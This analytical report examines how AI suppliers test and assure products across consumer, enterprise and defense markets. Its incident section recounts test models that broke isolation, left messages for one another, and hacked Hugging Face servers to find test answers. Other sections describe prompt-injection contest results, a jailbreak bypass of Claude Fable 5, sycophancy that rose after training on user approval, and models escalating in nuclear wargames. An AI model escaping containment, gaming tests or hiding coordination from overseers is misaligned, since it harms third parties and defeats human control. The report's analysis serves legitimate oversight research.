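Access then improved considerably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed in November and drew on extensive private data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold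 for automated research.

However, more access also brought more secrecy. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it couldn't discuss. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgment, but they know how much they are taking on trust.

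Concern about risk explains these reviews better than liability or buyer demand does. A customer could not easily sue over a general failure to rule out misalignment, and no large buyer is known to have demanded the reviews. However, SB 53's disclosure rules gave Anthropic another reason for them, and the company linked its October announcement to the White House Accord. The reviews cover models that may serve all three markets, so they provide little evidence about differences between those markets.

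### Surveys and disclosure indexes

No survey compares assurance effort for the same model across the three markets. The British evidence is mostly about suppliers of assurance. A UK government study published in November 2024 estimated that 524 companies, 84 of them specialists, were selling AI assurance in the country and together contributed about £1 billion to the economy. These figures don't show what the companies tested or how well they tested it.

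techUK's *A Maturing AI Assurance Ecosystem* (2025) compares defense with financial services, health, education, and justice and emergency services. It finds that each sector adapts common methods to its own risks and rules, and that health and defense have more money for AI pilots than education and justice. The trade body drew on discussions at events it held in June 2025. People who attend an event on AI assurance probably care about it more than their colleagues do, and techUK's members include companies that would profit from more of it.

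The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led from Stanford, scored 13 developers on 100 items of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, but both the questions and the companies had changed, so the fall doesn't reliably show that developers became more secretive. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66, and all three sell mainly to businesses. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35.

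The lower-scoring companies also have large business customers, and a smaller supplier may disclose more because it has a reputation to build, so the scores don't establish that only business customers demand openness. The index also measures disclosure rather than effort, so a company that publishes poor results can score well.

The 2025 AI Agent Index, released in February 2026, covers 30 agents. The researchers found no published results from internal safety tests for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. The index includes business products as well as consumer ones, so selling to businesses doesn't guarantee that a developer publishes test evidence. Only about a quarter of the developers responded when the researchers invited corrections, and the rest may or may not have had test results to send.

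The same uncertainty is much greater for classified systems. An index built on public documents omits secret tests, and a survey of civilian suppliers won't reach the cleared staff who run them. The public record doesn't show whether a classified model was tested, whether it failed, or whether anyone fixed the fault, so the military versions could be the most thoroughly tested of the three or the least.

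Secrecy can be partial, though. DOT&E's unclassified annual report has chapters on hypersonic missiles and nuclear submarines. It gives overall pass rates and leaves sensitive details to classified reports. METR has shown that an evaluator can state its conclusions and describe what it had to leave out. The Pentagon could publish a similar summary for the chatbot its staff use to fill in travel forms.

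## Independent tests of deployed products

Outsiders can test a product without its developer's help if they can get an account, so consumer chatbots are the easiest AI products to examine. Researchers interested in enterprise AI mostly attack models in simulated workplaces, and those interested in military AI test public models in simulated wars. A few studies send the same prompts to a chat app and to the API for the same model, and these come closest to measuring what difference the market makes.

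### Chatbots and people in crisis

People in a mental-health crisis may talk to a chatbot for hours, so a single question is a poor test. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT with 20-turn conversations. Another language model played the user in 14 scenarios involving psychosis, mania, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience, and research assistants pasted its messages into ChatGPT by hand. Two people graded every reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as suggesting outside help.

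In the app, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as GPT-5, but GPT-5 still flattered the user nearly once per reply. The two models suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o did so mostly near the start, while GPT-5 did so more as the conversation went on, when a user who is still spiralling probably needs it most. The test had only 14 conversations per model and the graders agreed moderately, so the large differences are more trustworthy than the exact figures.

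*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used 112 written cases and asked each chatbot how urgently the person needed care. The chatbots underestimated the urgency of an emergency 23 times, and each time they rated their confidence as high. But the researchers supplied a system prompt that defined the urgency levels and the answer format. Ordinary users wouldn't write one, so the results are better evidence about the models than about the apps as sold.

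In August 2025 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a test of ChatGPT in which its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They repeated their questions on a larger scale and judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful. The group chose questions likely to draw harmful answers and scored the responses itself, so a typical teenager would presumably get such answers much less often.

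### ChatGPT Health's advice on urgency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer feature for medical questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it through its web interface for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and whether a friend had called the symptoms nothing serious, which produced 960 responses. Each prompt required the app to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Three physicians had set the correct answers.

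In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health told the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. These emergencies involved only severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an extra test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, none of the app's 128 responses underestimated the urgency. The app also overestimated the urgency of some cases, recommending a doctor's appointment in 83 of 128 responses to patients who could have stayed at home.

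The researchers also checked the banner that links suicidal users to a crisis line. One patient said they had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only the patient's symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal lab results. Across 14 versions of seven suicidal cases, the banner appeared for only four. This is strong evidence that OpenAI's safeguard didn't work reliably.

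Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) dispute the 52% figure in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They ran the same 60 cases on six other models through APIs. With the original multiple-choice format, the models underestimated the urgency in 17% of responses to the emergencies. When the researchers rewrote the cases as ordinary patients' messages and let the models answer freely, the rate rose to 50%. But in every one of those errors the model recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as less than an emergency. The format had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case. Three models chose the emergency department in 0–24% of trials when they had to pick a letter, and in all trials when they could answer freely.

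The format therefore matters a great deal, and its effect is hard to predict, so 52% is a poor estimate of how often patients get dangerous advice. Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region, so their results don't show that it was safe. Their objection also barely applies to the banner results, since scoring those only required noting whether the banner appeared.

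In June, after the January test, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that a new model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gives this claim some outside support. On high-risk respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses, compared with 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. The questions differed from those in the January test, so the improvement could be smaller than it looks.

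### The version for hospitals

OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Healthcare, which it sells to hospitals, one day after its consumer product, ChatGPT Health. The table compares the two products at launch, using *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (OpenAI, 2026) and OpenAI's announcement of the hospital product (2026).

| | ChatGPT Health | ChatGPT for Healthcare |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A version of GPT-5 mini, according to Ramaswamy and colleagues | GPT-5.2 |
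| OpenAI's medical testing | Physicians' feedback and HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark | The same, plus several rounds of red-teaming by physicians |
| Evidence from live use | None cited | A study of a different OpenAI-based tool in Penda Health's clinics |
| Protection of patient data | Separate storage and extra encryption | Audit logs, encryption keys the hospital can manage, and an agreement under federal health privacy rules |
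| Use of conversations for training | Not for foundation models | None |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Not an intended use | Not an intended use under OpenAI's service terms |

The consumer and hospital versions shared much of their medical testing. Both announcements cite the same network of more than 260 physicians, who had reviewed over 600,000 model outputs. OpenAI may also have had physicians red-team the consumer version without mentioning it. The clearest advantages for hospitals are the model and the data protections.

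Risk doesn't explain this well. A doctor can catch a bad answer before it reaches the patient, whereas a consumer with asthma may be reading it alone at home. Buyer power explains it better, but only partly, because American privacy law requires hospitals to have that data agreement and gives individual consumers no similar leverage.

Ramaswamy and colleagues tested only the consumer version, so the asthma errors don't show how the hospital version would perform, particularly since the hospital version ran on a different model. A researcher can't simply sign up for the hospital version; OpenAI tells large hospitals to contact its sales team.

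### Agents that handle company data

An AI agent that reads a company's email or documents may come across instructions an attacker has hidden in them. If the agent follows those instructions, it could send out confidential files or take another forbidden action. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. They succeeded over 62,000 times, and none of the 22 models was close to immune. The average success rate was 5.7% for direct requests and 27.1% for hidden instructions. Hidden instructions worked 29.8% of the time when aimed at confidential data and 36.8% when aimed at prohibited actions. When the researchers retested models on a selected set of attacks, with ten tries per target, success approached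 100% against most models.

A later contest focused on hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (He and Zharmagambetov, 2026) reports 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The 41 scenarios involved agents that used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

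The two contests aren't comparable, so their results don't show that agents became several times safer within a year. In the later one, attackers also had to keep the user from noticing, which is harder. The reported rates may also have different denominators. Dividing all successes by all attempts gives 3.4% for the first contest and 3.2% for the second, which suggests little or no progress. The gap between models in the later contest is more informative because they faced the same scenarios. The most vulnerable model failed 17 times as often as the least vulnerable.

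Even a 0.5% chance that an attack succeeds may be too high for a company that receives a lot of email. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 100 of them would have a 39% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could do better.

Both contests tested models inside environments that the organisers had built. A company's own agent has different permissions and monitoring. An agent that can read email but not send it, for example, can do less damage. The results are therefore best read as evidence about the model a company buys rather than the system it runs. He and Zharmagambetov work at Meta, which also develops models, so this isn't a test by complete outsiders.

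### Language models in wargames

In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, language models controlled eight imaginary countries and chose their diplomatic and military actions. All five models tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. A version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training was the most erratic. Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive.

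*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, in simulated nuclear crises. The models chose from a scale on which 450 marked the first use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant full strategic nuclear war. All of them made nuclear threats, fewer used tactical weapons, and strategic war was rare. In two games GPT-5.2 chose 950 and 725, and a random element in the simulation then raised both to 1,000. The models sometimes became less aggressive, but never made even a symbolic concession when losing. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to nuclear proliferation and arms control.

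These results are not good evidence about military products, for two reasons. The tests used public models, and a military version may have different training, instructions and refusals. The scenarios are also artificial. A model playing a president in a text game may imitate a thriller character, and an officer is more likely to ask it to summarize intelligence reports than to make a decision about nuclear war.

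These objections limit what the wargames can prove, but they aren't evidence that the military versions are safer. Anthropic says that its government models refuse less when handling classified material, so customisation could plausibly make some of these tendencies worse. People with access could find out whether the military versions are safer by running the same scenarios on them and the public versions. Government staff have tested products such as Grok, so a complete lack of access isn't what prevents this comparison.

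### The same prompts in an app and an API

Each product adds instructions and filters that can change a model's answers, and a chat app may also route some questions to a different model. If two products answer the same prompts differently, tests of one are weak evidence about the other.

In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) tested four models for sycophancy, meaning excessive praise, agreement or validation. They collected 57,000 responses to posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For some posts, an AI judge scored whether the model validated the user, softened its criticism or accepted the user's framing. For others, they presented the same quarrel from both sides and checked whether the model told each person they were right. The table gives the share of responses that were sycophantic across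 all the measures.

| Model | Chat app | API |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 81.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.8% | 45.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 57.4% | 47.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 60.5% | 68.3% |

On the two-sided quarrels, DeepSeek told both people they were right in 82.3% of cases through the API but in only 43% through the app, a difference its average doesn't show. Klem and Peters note that validation can be appropriate sympathy, so not all of the sycophancy they measured is harmful. Validation is harder to defend when the model gives it to both sides of the same quarrel.

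Accuracy also differs between APIs and chatbot interfaces. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, gave seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems the same questions from nine benchmarks. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For GPT-5.4 the gap was 4.6 points, about as large as the difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' hidden instructions barely reduced the gap.

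The ChatGPT accounts used in the tests were on the Enterprise plan, so the ChatGPT part of this gap is between two products that businesses buy. The chat interface itself therefore seems to matter, whoever the customer is.

In other tests, the app was more cautious than the API. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) submitted 100 statements on sensitive subjects such as religion, hate speech and crime. An AI judge classified 18% of responses as moderated in both the Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 apps, compared with 9% and 13% respectively through the APIs. However, the judge's decisions agreed only slightly with those of human reviewers.

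The direction of the difference between app and API can also change from one model to the next. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o behaved far better in the app, where it suggested outside help 40 times as often as through the API, while GPT-5 behaved slightly worse in the app. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) sent 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and the API. With GPT-5.3, 98% of the app's responses invited the user to continue the conversation, compared with 71% of the API's. With GPT-5.4, the figures were 67% for the app and 99% for the API. The medical content differed much less than the style, which is mildly reassuring for anyone who uses API tests to judge medical advice.

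The evidence doesn't show that consumers consistently get the safer or the more dangerous version, but it does suggest that researchers often test the wrong product. Klem and Peters cite a review in which 96% of 113 studies of sycophancy relied mainly on APIs. Sycophancy matters most to consumers who confide in an app, so independent evidence on user welfare is weaker than one would expect from the number of studies.

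More flattery and more moderation would also make commercial sense. Customers may enjoy being told they are right, while an answer that helps someone commit a crime could bring bad publicity or a lawsuit. But these studies measure behaviour, not assurance effort. A company could test its app exhaustively and still choose a flattering version because customers prefer it.

### The experiment that would isolate the market

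None of these comparisons covers the consumer, enterprise and defense versions of one model. OpenAI sells all three, so a suitable experiment would compare the ordinary ChatGPT app, ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and the version on GenAI.mil. OpenAI would privately confirm to the testers that all four were running the same underlying model. The testers would send identical prompts to all four within seconds of each other, as Wang and colleagues did, and graders wouldn't know which product produced each answer.

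The prompts should cover claims that matter more to some customers than to others, such as factual accuracy, resistance to hidden instructions and responses to a suicidal user. Evaluators could then remove each product's instructions and filters one at a time to find the cause of any difference. A tester with a security clearance could use unclassified prompts on GenAI.mil and publish only the differences in scores.

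The experiment would have to be large. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 15% one takes about 700 independent trials per product by the usual statistical standards. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,000, and rates that small matter for the most dangerous failures.

The testers should also measure effort more directly, for example by reporting the same fault through each product's support channel and recording how long the fix takes. If OpenAI repaired a fault for Enterprise customers in two days and for consumers in two months, that would be stronger evidence of buyer power than any difference in the products' answers.

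### What outsiders can't measure

Tests measure how often a product fails on chosen prompts, not how many people are harmed. OpenAI says more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. If one in 10,000 of them has an emergency like those in the January test, an error rate of 8% would mean about 1,800 people a week get advice that isn't urgent enough, and a rate of 52% would mean about 12,000. If the true share is one in 1,000, both numbers are ten times as large. Only OpenAI has the conversations needed to estimate that share.

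Most of the tests also used new conversations with no memory of the user. Real users may have months of history with a chatbot or have connected their medical records to it, and either could change the answers.

A test result can become outdated without anyone knowing. Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-5 through the API in October 2025 and compared the results with those from August for the same prompts. In August, harmful behaviour was about ten times as common as helpful behaviour. By October the ratio had roughly reversed, although the model's name was the same. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) reports a change in the web app but not the API. In November 2025, Grok 4.1 Fast gave a pseudo-scientific claim a score of 75 through the API and 72 on the web. In a later round, the API score was still about 75, but the average web score had dropped to 5.5.

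Testing an app is also slow. Lipphardt and colleagues couldn't automate their prompts, so they entered them by hand. Wang and colleagues automated theirs, but limited themselves to 150 every three hours and warned that companies' terms may forbid automated prompting. Pu and colleagues want regulators to require developers of consumer health AI to offer researchers an API that reproduces what consumers see.

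That would help with products anyone can buy, but not with the hospital and military versions. Some people who use those versions could already run simple tests. A service member with a GenAI.mil account could paste in Pu and colleagues' 50 questions in an afternoon, but would probably need permission to publish the answers.

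## Incidents and how suppliers responded

When an AI product fails in public, outsiders can sometimes learn things they couldn't learn from testing the finished product, such as when the supplier noticed the fault and how long the repair took. Two public collections record many of these failures: the AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

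### What the databases count

Neither collection sorts incidents into consumer, enterprise and defense markets. The OECD monitor labels them by industry. Its "Consumer services" label includes a finding by Canadian regulators that ChatGPT broke privacy laws, while a failure inside a company could appear under banking, health or any other industry. The label for government, security and defense covers police forces and ministries as well as armies.

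The totals are also hard to interpret because they combine incidents with hazards, which could plausibly cause harm but haven't yet. The monitor listed about 17,930 incidents and hazards in late September 2026. One entry, OECD's *US Launches AI Acceleration Strategy for Military Dominance*, records a Pentagon strategy document. The entry lists death as a type of harm, although nobody has been hurt, according to its explanation. A count of defense entries would include this announcement along with actual failures.

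*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compiled 9,001 incidents since 2016 by screening the OECD's records for actual harm, adding two other databases and merging duplicates. For 1,901 of these, the researchers found US securities filings by the companies involved from before and after the incident. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of these incidents themselves.

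Almost everything else comes from journalists. The OECD monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The AI Incident Database also relies on news coverage, and its editors' interests affect what it includes. One editor, Atherton (2026), notes that the 148 incidents added from May to July included a cluster from Kosovo and some older cases.

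Incident databases that rely on press reports overrepresent consumer failures. A ChatGPT user can post a screenshot, and a bereaved family can file a public lawsuit. A bank whose model misreads loan documents has reasons to settle the matter quietly with its supplier, and its contract may require it to. A soldier who publishes a classified system's mistake may go to prison. The real reporting rates are unknown, but if, hypothetically, journalists heard of one in 20 consumer failures and one in 1,000 military ones, equal numbers of failures would produce 50 consumer entries for every military entry.

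Consumer products also have far more users, so some of the imbalance is probably real. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, separate three things that a raw count combines: how often people report harm, how many people are exposed to it, and how often exposure leads to harm. They searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. One of the 2025 entries uses figures OpenAI released about its users, which probably explains most of the increase. Outsiders could not have produced those figures, and no supplier has published an equivalent for its enterprise or military customers.

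The databases cover even consumer harms unevenly. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which studies 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that they favor sudden and legally visible events. A child's growing dependence on a chatbot is likely to be underrepresented because it seldom produces a newsworthy event.

Securities filings offer a partial check on press reports because companies can be liable for misleading statements in them. Allmendinger and colleagues found that filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security holes, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media. Companies disclose the risks that could cost them money, as the law requires. This fits the liability explanation for disclosure but is little evidence about testing. The 67% also overstates how specific the disclosures were, since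 almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI.

### Reporting deadlines

A legal duty to report incidents could fill some of the gaps in press coverage. The table lists the main reporting deadlines that apply to AI suppliers and one that Congress is considering.

| Rule | Who tells whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers tell the state | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
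| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Large frontier developers tell the state | Serious safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Signatories tell the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents involving the most capable models | 2 days for major disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Enterprise data agreements | The supplier tells the customer | Breaches of the customer's data | Usually "without undue delay"; some set a number of hours |
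| Pentagon cyber rule (DFARS 252.204-7012) | Contractors tell the Pentagon | Cyber incidents affecting sensitive defense information or the systems that hold it | 72 hours |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill (proposed) | AI contractors with Pentagon deals of $100 million or more tell the Pentagon | National security incidents, such as theft of a model's weights; material vulnerabilities and worrying model behaviour | 72 hours for security incidents; 7 days for the rest |

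The enterprise rules and the existing military rules concern data and the systems that hold it. If a model gives a bank or an army thousands of wrong answers but leaks no data, neither set of rules requires the supplier to report it. Consumers have no general right to be told about such a fault either.

The bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would go further than the current military rule. Vincent reports that contractors would have to describe past evasions of safeguards and unprompted autonomous actions, and certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate. A powerful customer would learn about some dangers to outsiders as well as to itself, although Banks presents the bill mainly as a defense against spies and insider threats.

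These reports may never reach the public. Mengesha and colleagues note that neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires public disclosure, and that European reports go to different authorities with no duty to combine them. Many deadlines also start only when the company discovers the incident or that it is material. A supplier that doesn't look for incidents, or whose staff don't recognise them, can comply without reporting anything.

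### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this version got through the company's tests.

OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding and general behaviour looked good, and in a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also checked answers about suicide and health. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, even though the company was researching emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the user trial and launched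 anyway.

The user trial was a poor check because users' approval had helped cause the problem. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI rewarded what it could easily measure and an unmeasured quality got worse, which is the kind of failure Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory of incentives predicts.

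Users complained publicly about the update, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that AI experts and former executives had joined them. OpenAI says it watched feedback and internal signals for two days, and by Sunday 27 April it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, which reduced the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted roughly five days.

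According to The Decoder (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 29 April that the rollback was complete for free accounts and would reach paying customers later that day. If buyer power had set the order, paying customers would have come first, but a gap of a few hours could easily have a technical cause. Businesses that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o through the API probably avoided the update altogether, since OpenAI doesn't normally change those versions. ChatGPT users didn't have the option of protecting themselves in advance this way.

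OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if user trials looked good. It added sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early. These changes were new assurance work, whereas the rollback only removed the latest fault. Later tests of GPT-4o by Kirgis and colleagues showed that the restored model was still far from safe.

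### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Anthropic released Fable to the public with strong safeguards and gave a few trusted partners access to Mythos with fewer. Before the launch, the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

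Researchers at Amazon, which sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, then found a narrower bypass. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. The government learned of their report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those on its staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) says a US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department.

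Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who ran a script to detect the cutoff, lost access at 9:59 pm, just over four and a half hours after the order arrived. Any business product that depended on Fable might suddenly stop working. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to consider whether they needed to repeat their validation before switching to another model. The law firm called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

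The government cited national security, but its letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The government had a plausible reason for caution, since Fable contained the same model as Mythos, which could find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using those abilities. An official who had just seen one bypass might reasonably have feared that a worse one would follow.

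Anthropic replied that the bypass had unlocked no special capabilities. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could also reproduce the single exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. This is strong evidence that the reported bypass added little danger, but weaker evidence that no worse bypass existed. It also comes from the company whose product was off the market, although Anthropic says government testers agreed that its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

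To make the model available again, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic had found could identify the same vulnerabilities. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards stopped these requests, the new classifier may therefore have made little difference to what an attacker could learn.

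The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public got access again the next day, almost 19 days after the order. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That makes sense if officials trusted the organisations using it, but it also means who the customers were mattered more than the product's safeguards.

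### Scoring a bypass

Part of the dispute arose because the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its proposal scores four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond tools that are already widely available.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
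- **Ease of weaponization:** how little skill and effort someone needs to turn it into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily others could find or obtain the technique.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's bypass would score low on capability gain and breadth. It might score high on ease, because Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The proposal doesn't specify how to combine the four scores, and the method affects the overall result. Adding them could make an easy bypass that unlocks nothing new look moderately serious, while multiplying them would give it a total of zero because its capability gain is zero.

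Because the score measures what an attacker gains over existing tools, the same bypass will score lower as competitors release more capable models, even if an attacker can do just as much damage with it. Knowing how much one flaw adds to the danger helps a developer decide what to repair first, but a government may care more about the total danger from all the models on the market.

Anthropic promises to start deploying initial protections against the most severe class of bypass as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch reports around the clock. Neither measure depends on whether a consumer, a company or an agency reports the problem.

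### OpenAI's accidental attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their hacking ability. OpenAI ran the test to decide what safeguards its models would need, so work meant to produce assurance harmed an outside company. In the test, called ExploitGym, models try to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off the filters it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full abilities.

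Most of the attack came from an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, but in a version with reduced safeguards. The models were supposed to work in isolation. They found previously unknown flaws in a service that supplied them with software packages, used it to reach the internet and left messages there for one another. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed in the messages were among those 198. The models attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers.

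OpenAI's technical report contains a chronology of the warnings that the company missed:

- In late May, an internal team saw a model using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the people on call advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary.
- On 4 July, the models' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI took it offline the next day, closed some of the holes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.
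- On 8 July, models reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried it out but that the company didn't know which model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, OpenAI began stopping the tests in response to an alert about its own systems. It connected the two incidents on 20 July, told Hugging Face and went public on 21 July.

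The incident did not involve a customer market in the usual sense. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the attack didn't affect its customer data or products. Outside OpenAI, the models attacked Hugging Face, used accounts on four other services, and broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Fortune (2026) reported that Modal's own infrastructure was unharmed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Hugging Face as saying that the only customer assets accessed were challenge solutions in five datasets. The models also obtained credentials for much of Hugging Face's infrastructure, so the damage could have been far worse.

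The attack showed that paying customers and the public were using better-guarded models than the ones OpenAI was testing for dangerous abilities. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software surrounding the model in ChatGPT could make it over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. OpenAI also had monitors that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The gap between products and internal tests is hard to reconcile with the idea that assurance effort follows risk, though OpenAI had to turn off some safeguards to measure those abilities.

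OpenAI responded by shutting down the research model, isolating its tests more strictly and extending its monitoring. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it's a false alarm. The company also paused some training of models meant for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's report.

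### What determined the speed

| | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 bypass | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Expert testers' doubts before launch | Amazon's report | Staff observations in late May |
| What prompted action | User feedback and internal signals | Government order | Alert about OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
| Containment | Partial fix by 27 April, rollback complete on 29 April | Access cut off in about 4.5 hours | Tests halted from 19 July, research model fully stopped on 25 July |
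| Public disclosure | 29 April, with more detail on 2 May | Same day as the order | 21 July, with a full report on 26 August |
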